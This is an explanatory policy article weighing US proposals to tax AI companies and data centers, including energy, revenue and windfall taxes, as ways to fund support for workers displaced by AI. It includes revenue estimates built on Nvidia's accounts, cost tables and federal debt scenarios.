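In a May column for Time, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a tax on the energy that data centers use, along with a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) does not give a rate for her energy tax. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in August that would tax data centers with a capacity of more than one megawatt at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas estimates that it would raise $1.76 billion a year.

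Electricity is easy to measure, and a data center has to pay for it whether or not anyone makes a profit. The data center's owner would pay the tax and might pass it on to the lab. The example lab's two gigawatts come to 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the tax would cost the lab at most $175 million, about a tenth of Casar's tax. To raise Casar's $1.8 billion from this lab, Warren would need a rate of about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which could more than double what some data centers pay for power.

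Salinas's electricity tax would track job losses poorly. A lab may use a lot of electricity to train a model that has not yet replaced anyone, while an efficient model can take over office work using very little. If chips become more efficient, the tax bill for each replaced worker falls. A better reason to tax electricity is that data centers strain power grids and local communities. Salinas would spend the money on housing, public lands and hazardous waste cleanup, among other things.

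Warren's spending plans are closer to Shah's aim. She would spend the revenue on health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance, according to Common Dreams. Of these, unemployment insurance would probably replace lost pay fastest, because every state already has an office that pays it, while a new dividend fund or jobs agency would have to be set up first.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the Senate's tax committee, proposed taxing data centers on their revenue instead. In a paper of 6 August, his staff suggested using some of the money to help workers displaced by AI. Thomson Reuters reports that he planned to release a draft bill in the autumn. A revenue tax tracks the growth of the business better than an electricity tax, but it also applies to data centers that are losing money. It would affect the example lab only through the rent the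 lab pays for computing.

### Changing the balance between labor and capital

Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, mainly income and payroll taxes. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of companies, the government will lose revenue unless it taxes those owners more. Many tax specialists would therefore change how the country taxes capital in general rather than create a special tax on AI.

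Daron Acemoglu and two other economists estimated in 2020 that taxes take about 25% of income from labor but only about 5% of income from equipment and software. Michel doubts those numbers in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* and cites critics who found flaws in the method. A smaller gap could still encourage some automation. An employer pays $7,650 in payroll tax on a $100,000 salary, so it would replace the worker with equally good AI that cost $105,000. Without that tax, it would keep the worker.

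Cutting payroll taxes would save only jobs like that one, where AI costs nearly as much as a person. If AI costs $30,000, the employer saves a lot by replacing the worker with or without the cut. Cutting the worker's half of the payroll tax would immediately raise take-home pay for people who still have a job, which would help consumer spending. It would also reduce the money available for people who don't, unless the government taxed capital more to make up for it.

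The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, in *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI*, sets out several ways to do that. One is to tax some of the largest investment gains as they build up, or when the owner dies, without waiting for a sale. The example lab's shareholders gained $1 trillion. If they were all American taxpayers and the government taxed that gain at 20%, it would collect $200 billion in cash, though many shareholders would have to sell shares to pay. A windfall tax on the lab would collect nothing. Shah didn't specify whose gains he wanted to tax, so this may be closer to what he meant than a tax on AI companies.

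Another option is to tax profitable technology companies more effectively. The corporate tax rate is 21%, but Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. Casar's 3% tax would raise about $3.2 billion a year from Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter pace, far less than the $75 billion in tax breaks that those four companies and Nvidia received in 2025. Some of those breaks only delay tax, but the government could clearly collect more from companies that already make large profits than from the labs.

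Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood offer a different compromise in Brookings' *Future tax policy*. They would distinguish AI that people buy for its own sake, such as a household's chatbot subscription, from AI that businesses use to produce other things, such as a factory's planning software. Taxing the software makes the factory's products more expensive to produce and may lead the factory to use a worse method to avoid the tax. On this reasoning, Casar's tax falls largely on the wrong customers, since businesses account for much of the labs' revenue. But a tax on households' chatbots would do nothing to slow layoffs, and the people Shah wants to help would pay part of it.

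Gordon and Patel, who favor higher taxes on capital in general, think a special AI tax would slow the use of AI without raising enough to make much difference to the national debt. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation told Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized", and he would stick to reforms that make sense whether or not those predictions come true. A broad tax on capital could be such a reform, but it would lack the automatic link to job losses that Shah wanted. Congress would have to add that link on the spending side, for example by making unemployment benefits larger and longer when white-collar employment falls.

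## Would the tax raise enough, and what would it deter?

Paying 4 million displaced workers $45,000 a year each would cost $180 billion. For someone who earned $90,000, that is half of the lost salary. State unemployment insurance usually pays about half of a worker's former wage too, but only up to a cap and for 26 weeks, as the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

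The table varies the number of workers and the payment. The smallest payment is what the United States now spends per unemployed worker, according to Yale Budget Lab research covered by Fortune (2026). The middle payment equals half pay for 26 weeks on a $90,000 salary.

| Displaced workers | $5,500 each | $22,500 each | $45,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $5.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $45 billion |
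| 4 million | $22 billion | $90 billion | $180 billion |
| 16.4 million (10% of all jobs) | $90 billion | $369 billion | $738 billion |

The bill is smaller if some of these people find other work. Under wage insurance, the government makes up part of the difference between a worker's old and new pay. A federal program used to pay half of the difference, for up to two years, to workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. If 2 million of the 4 million find jobs at $60,000 and get $15,000 each in wage insurance, while the other 2 million get $45,000 each, the total is $120 billion.

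The government would also lose tax revenue. A worker earning $90,000 and their employer together pay $13,770 a year in payroll tax, and the worker, if unmarried, owes about $11,000 in federal income tax. For 4 million workers, that comes to $99 billion a year. The corporate tax would recover some of this. If the employer spends $30,000 on AI and keeps the other $60,000 as taxable profit, it owes $12,600 on that profit, about half of the tax lost per worker.

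Price and Suresh of the research institute RAND reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2026), they find that higher corporate profits would not fully replace the lost taxes on labor unless corporate tax rates rose significantly. This is plausible because payroll taxes raise far more than corporate taxes. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

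The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considers the worry overblown. Its paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only if labor's share of income fell dramatically for many years, and that this is unlikely because displaced workers will find new jobs. That may be right over a decade, but those workers would still need money during the months they spend looking.

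### A rough estimate of the revenue

Shah gave no rate or baseline, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The one below assumes a 40% tax on operating profit above the average of the previous two financial years. Nvidia is the only large AI company whose profits come mostly from AI and are easy to read from its accounts. Its annual results show operating profits of $81.5 billion and $130.4 billion for those two years. It made $117.3 billion in the first half of the current year, as NVIDIA (2026) reported in August, and $77.5 billion in the third quarter.

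| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's profit this year | The fourth quarter is the same as the third | $272 billion |
| Nvidia's baseline | Average of the previous two years | $106 billion |
| Nvidia's excess profit | Profit minus baseline | $166 billion |
| Cloud companies' excess profit from AI | A guess for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | $100 billion |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's excess profit | Both are making operating losses | $0 |
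| Excess profit that escapes the tax | One-fifth of the total | $53 billion |
| Excess profit the tax reaches | The remaining four-fifths | $213 billion |
| Windfall tax | 40% | $85 billion |
| Corporate tax lost | Companies deduct the windfall tax, as oil companies did in the 1980s | $18 billion |
| Net revenue | | $67 billion |

That is 37% of the $180 billion, enough to pay 1.5 million people $45,000 each or 4 million people about $16,800 each. Even if the tax took 100% of the excess profit it covers, it would net only $168 billion.

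The revenue estimate depends heavily on the guess about the cloud companies. If they have no excess profit, the tax would net $42 billion, and each $100 billion of excess profit they do have adds $25 billion. The assumption that one-fifth escapes is based on the oil and mining industry, where multinationals keep about that share of their boom-time profits in low-tax countries.

A different baseline would raise more revenue. Nvidia had about $262 billion in shareholders' equity and debt in July. If the tax exempted only a 10% return on that capital, Nvidia's baseline would fall to $26 billion and total net revenue would rise to $87 billion. Lawmakers could also base the tax on pre-tax profit, which for Nvidia included $23.7 billion of gains on shares in other companies in the first half of the year. That would reach some of the AI wealth that a tax on operating profit misses, but Nvidia would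 owe tax on gains it could lose before selling the shares.

### Borrow first, or save first

Only the payments support consumer spending, and the government can make them before it collects any tax. At an interest rate of 4.5%, borrowing $180 billion for one year of support would cost about $8 billion a year, roughly what the government already pays in interest every three days (Fortune puts its interest bill at $88 billion a month). A windfall tax netting $67 billion a year could repay the loan, with interest, in just under three years.

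Borrowing suits a short crisis, but if 4 million people needed support every year, the tax would fall $113 billion short each year and the debt would keep growing.

The government could instead collect the tax now and save the money. At $67 billion a year, it would have about $200 billion after three years, slightly more than the cost of supporting 4 million people for one year. Taking money out of the economy before anyone has lost a job would do little harm now, with inflation at 3.8% and the Federal Reserve likely to raise interest rates, though it would be a mistake in a slump.

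Saving first also guards against profits peaking before job losses do. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper on the risk of over-investment, puts the expected capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $700 billion in 2026. If this spending slowed and Nvidia's operating profit fell by about half, from $272 billion to last year's $130 billion, the net revenue from taxing it would fall by 85%, from $42 billion to $6 billion, because most of the remaining profit would be below the baseline. Employers could still keep replacing staff with the chips already running.

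AI labs might instead become very profitable only after many people have lost their jobs, or might put off taxable profit by spending their surplus on growth. In their Brookings paper, Korinek and Lockwood imagine AI companies that reinvest most of what they earn and so pay little tax. They present this as a hypothetical, but fast-growing companies already do something similar.

### Payments that start automatically

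With automatic triggers, like those in Shah's March plan, Congress would not have to pass a new law after the layoffs begin. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on how voters might react to AI, proposes a version in which AI labs commit to sharing profits and compensating people only if measured unemployment reaches a certain level.

Whether the payments ever began would depend on which measure triggered them. The essay predicts a populist backlash once unemployment has risen by 2 percentage points, and Congress could use the same figure as a trigger. But if half of Shah's 4.1 million displaced workers found other jobs, unemployment would rise by only 1.2 points and the payments wouldn't start. White-collar employment would be a closer measure of what Shah fears. Payments could start, for example, when its three-month average is 2% lower than a year earlier. A drop of that size,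 about 1.6 million jobs, would be unlikely to come from sampling error alone. The law would also need a rule for missing data, such as the gap that the October 2025 shutdown left.

Making payments depend on AI having caused each layoff is much harder. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), Bunn and Muresiano of the Tax Foundation point to the trade program. Few eligible workers ever got its benefits, mainly because it is difficult to show that trade caused a particular layoff. Unemployment insurance does not depend on why a job disappeared, so a trigger could increase and extend its payments for everyone who is laid off. But longer benefits may lengthen some job searches, because people tend to look harder for work as their benefits run out. Wage insurance has less of this problem because workers receive it only after taking a job.

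Casar's bill instead ties its trigger to the tax rate. A higher rate would raise more money in a crisis only if AI companies' sales held up. A trigger tied to payments would work even if sales fell, because the government could borrow to cover the shortfall.

### Four scenarios for the federal debt

Any new support would come on top of a federal debt that CBO expects to grow from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 30 years. Dynan and colleagues calculated how AI might change that path if Congress left taxes and benefits alone. They chose the scenarios as illustrations and gave them no probabilities. In the table, productivity means output from a given amount of labor and capital, and the growth shown is in addition to CBO's forecast.

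| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 126% |
| Owners of capital win | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

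AI leaves the debt 39 to 49 points lower than it would otherwise be, but the debt still rises in all four scenarios. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let benefits and public services fall so far behind private incomes, so the improvement may be smaller.

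Gordon and Patel write that the debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to high earners. But it falls just as much in the second scenario, where nobody loses a job, so the job losses aren't the reason. The debt falls more in both scenarios than in the first because high earners pay a higher tax rate.

The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth of the second but the same debt, because the tax system takes less from capital. Dynan and colleagues assume the government would collect 15% of the additional capital income, compared with an average of 25.9% of what the top fifth earn. If it collected 25.9% instead, the debt would end up at 81% of GDP, lower than today. This is a strong argument for taxing capital more, though not for taxing only AI companies.

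The third scenario is closest to Shah's. About 3 million people are out of work at any given time because of AI, but the losses build up over ten years instead of 18 months. Dynan and colleagues also assume that the remaining workers make up the lost output, so their figures leave out the effect a collapse in spending would have on the debt. But they make a more cautious version of Shah's argument about the fourth scenario, warning that income would shift to people who save a lot and total demand might fall short for years.

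Their list of possible responses grows with the damage. If only inequality rises, Congress could make taxes and benefits more progressive. If people lose jobs, it could add longer unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training matched to local employers' needs. For permanent job losses, they consider public jobs caring for children and older people, earlier retirement, higher taxes on capital, public ownership of shares and a universal basic income. A basic income with payments of $15,000 each would cost more than $5 trillion a year.

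Since nobody knows which scenario is coming, they see most value in policies that would be useful in several. Their examples are a small, modernized version of the trade program and modest public purchases of shares, which Congress could expand later. They also suggest automatic triggers, which could start the share purchases when capital's share of income passes a set level, for example. They don't recommend a windfall tax and call it a "daunting challenge" to define an AI company or work out how much of a company's profit comes from AI.

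Ordinary taxes might raise more than a windfall tax if AI makes the economy grow quickly. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project up to $216 billion of extra federal revenue by 2030 in a rapid-growth scenario, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). That is more than the $180 billion from the windfall tax, and the gain would be about twice as large if labor kept its current share of income. Iselin says in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) that without big changes to capital taxes, the government "will be leaving a lot of revenue on the table". Reason (2026) estimates that one extra point of productivity growth a year would bring in $834 billion annually by 2036, but the projected deficit for that year is $4.4 trillion. Aid to displaced workers would have to compete with every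 other use of the extra money.

### Would it slow useful investment?

The tax's effect on investment depends heavily on how companies may deduct the cost of their equipment. Suppose a company buys a server for $100 that brings in $110 a year later, a return of 10%. If it can deduct the full price at once from other profits, a 21% tax saves it $21, so the server costs $79. After tax it keeps $86.90 of the $110, which is still a return of 10%. The government has in effect paid 21% of the cost in exchange for 21% of the proceeds, so the tax does not make the purchase less worthwhile. The tax raises extra money only from equipment that earns more than a normal return.

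In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu of the Tax Foundation therefore argues that the country already has a tax on AI profits, and that full deductions would focus it on "supernormal" ones. This is a good argument against a complicated new tax, but it also weakens the case against taxing windfalls more heavily, because even a higher corporate tax would do little to discourage purchases that companies can fully deduct. CBO's $404 billion is about $19 billion for each percentage point of the 21% rate, so adding four points might raise roughly as much as the windfall tax in the estimate. But the increase would apply to every profitable corporation, and a lab without profits could not use the deductions right away.

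Nvidia could probably pay without cutting back its own work. In the first half of its financial year, it spent $4.4 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets and $13.4 billion on research, but $39 billion buying back its own shares. Its part of the windfall tax would be about $53 billion for the whole year, which it could cover by buying back fewer shares. But it also spent $42.4 billion on stakes in other companies. If it cut those purchases instead, the tax would reduce the money available to labs and data centers, some of which need it to stay in business.

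Senator Warner's bill would end the immediate deduction for many AI data centers. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, about $26 billion of it in the first four, and shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. They object that it mostly brings forward tax that companies would pay later. That is a weakness in a plan to reduce the debt, but a possible advantage for Shah, who expects the job losses soon.

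A tax on sales is more likely than a windfall tax to make a data center unprofitable. The Cato Institute (2026) cites a model by Walczak of a data center that cost $1 billion to build and makes a pre-tax profit of $33 million on $220 million in revenue. A 3% tax on revenue would take $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes take an estimated 80% of the profit, nothing would be left. A windfall tax on returns above 10% would take nothing, because the data center earns only 3.3% on what it cost to build.

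### Who would bear the cost

A company that already charges its most profitable price has no reason to raise that price when its excess profit is taxed, so its shareholders bear most of the cost at first. If the tax later discouraged people from building chip factories or funding labs, computing would become scarcer, and customers would bear part of the cost through higher prices.

The shareholders who lose money because of the tax may not be the ones who got the windfall. Investors who expect the tax will pay less for the shares, so the loss falls on whoever owns them when the news comes out. Someone who bought Nvidia shares the week before, at a price that already included years of expected profits, would lose money even though earlier owners had collected the windfall. Many of those late buyers are ordinary people saving for retirement.

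Sellers can pass taxes on sales to customers more easily, and these taxes can build up along a supply chain. A 3% tax on every sale would total $930,000 if an employer paid a lab $15 million, the lab paid a cloud company $10 million, and the cloud company spent $6 million on chips. That is 6.2% of what the employer paid. Employers could pass some of the tax on to their own customers, including the households Shah wants to protect.

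### Profits abroad and competition with China

An American tax would not reach some of the largest AI profits. TSMC pays most of its tax in Taiwan, and Samsung and SK Hynix pay most of theirs in South Korea. If those governments introduced windfall taxes, the money would go to Taiwanese and Korean households rather than American ones. Still, Nvidia earns far more on its products than its suppliers do, so an American tax would reach the largest single share of the chip profits.

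American companies could also record more of their profits abroad. The Windfall Trust contrasts profits with wages, which employers report automatically and workers cannot easily move. Nvidia expects to pay 16% to 18% of its income in tax this year, below the US rate of 21%, though such a gap can have causes other than avoidance, such as research credits. A 40% windfall tax would give companies a much stronger reason to move profits out of its reach.

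Congress could respond by taxing American companies' excess profit wherever they record it, which would remove much of the benefit of moving it. Over time, some companies might move their headquarters abroad, and new ones might start up there. Dynan and colleagues, like Bearer-Friend and Polcz, think public ownership of shares would be harder to avoid.

Lautz and colleagues fear that the data-center proposals would push investment overseas and erode America's lead in AI. Critics of AI taxes often say more bluntly that China would win. The risk is real for a tax that makes American AI more expensive to use, since customers could switch to Chinese models that anyone can download. The risk is smaller for a tax on Nvidia's windfall, because the company's August forecast assumed no sales of data-center computing products to China, which left little business there to lose. Nvidia's research costs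 are also only about a ninth of its operating profit. China would benefit mainly if the tax discouraged investors from funding the next generation of American companies, which depends on whether investors believed Congress would tax only windfalls.

### Is it too early?

Bunn and Muresiano think Congress should not redesign the tax system around job losses that are still speculative. About 63 million people started jobs in the United States in 2025 and about as many left one, so even large layoff announcements are small compared with normal turnover. They would use existing taxes and repair unemployment insurance, which would be useful whether or not AI causes mass layoffs. White-collar employment has not fallen sharply since February, which supports their view.

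Existing taxes capture part of the windfall. Nvidia's income tax expense rose from $7.9 billion in the first half of its last financial year to $23.4 billion in the first half of this one. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the total tax on above-normal profits is about 28%, including what shareholders pay on their gains. Bunn and Muresiano add that investors will owe tax on the rise in value of their AI shares when they sell. But if investors die without selling, their heirs owe no income tax under current law on the gain up to that point.

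Nvidia is already earning excess profit, but the 4 million workers have not yet been displaced. A windfall tax passed today would raise tens of billions of dollars a year before there was anyone to spend it on, and Congress would be tempted to use the money for something else. Supporters argue that passing the tax early is low-risk insurance because it collects little if no windfall arrives, but that argument is weaker when the windfall arrives before the layoffs.

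Waiting also carries risks. In the 2000s, when imports from China wiped out many American factory jobs, much of the policy debate came only after the damage was entrenched. Dynan and colleagues add that if AI makes the owners of capital much richer, they may become powerful enough to block a tax. Congress could pass the payments and their trigger now and leave the tax until later, but it might then have the most trouble taxing the companies best able to pay.
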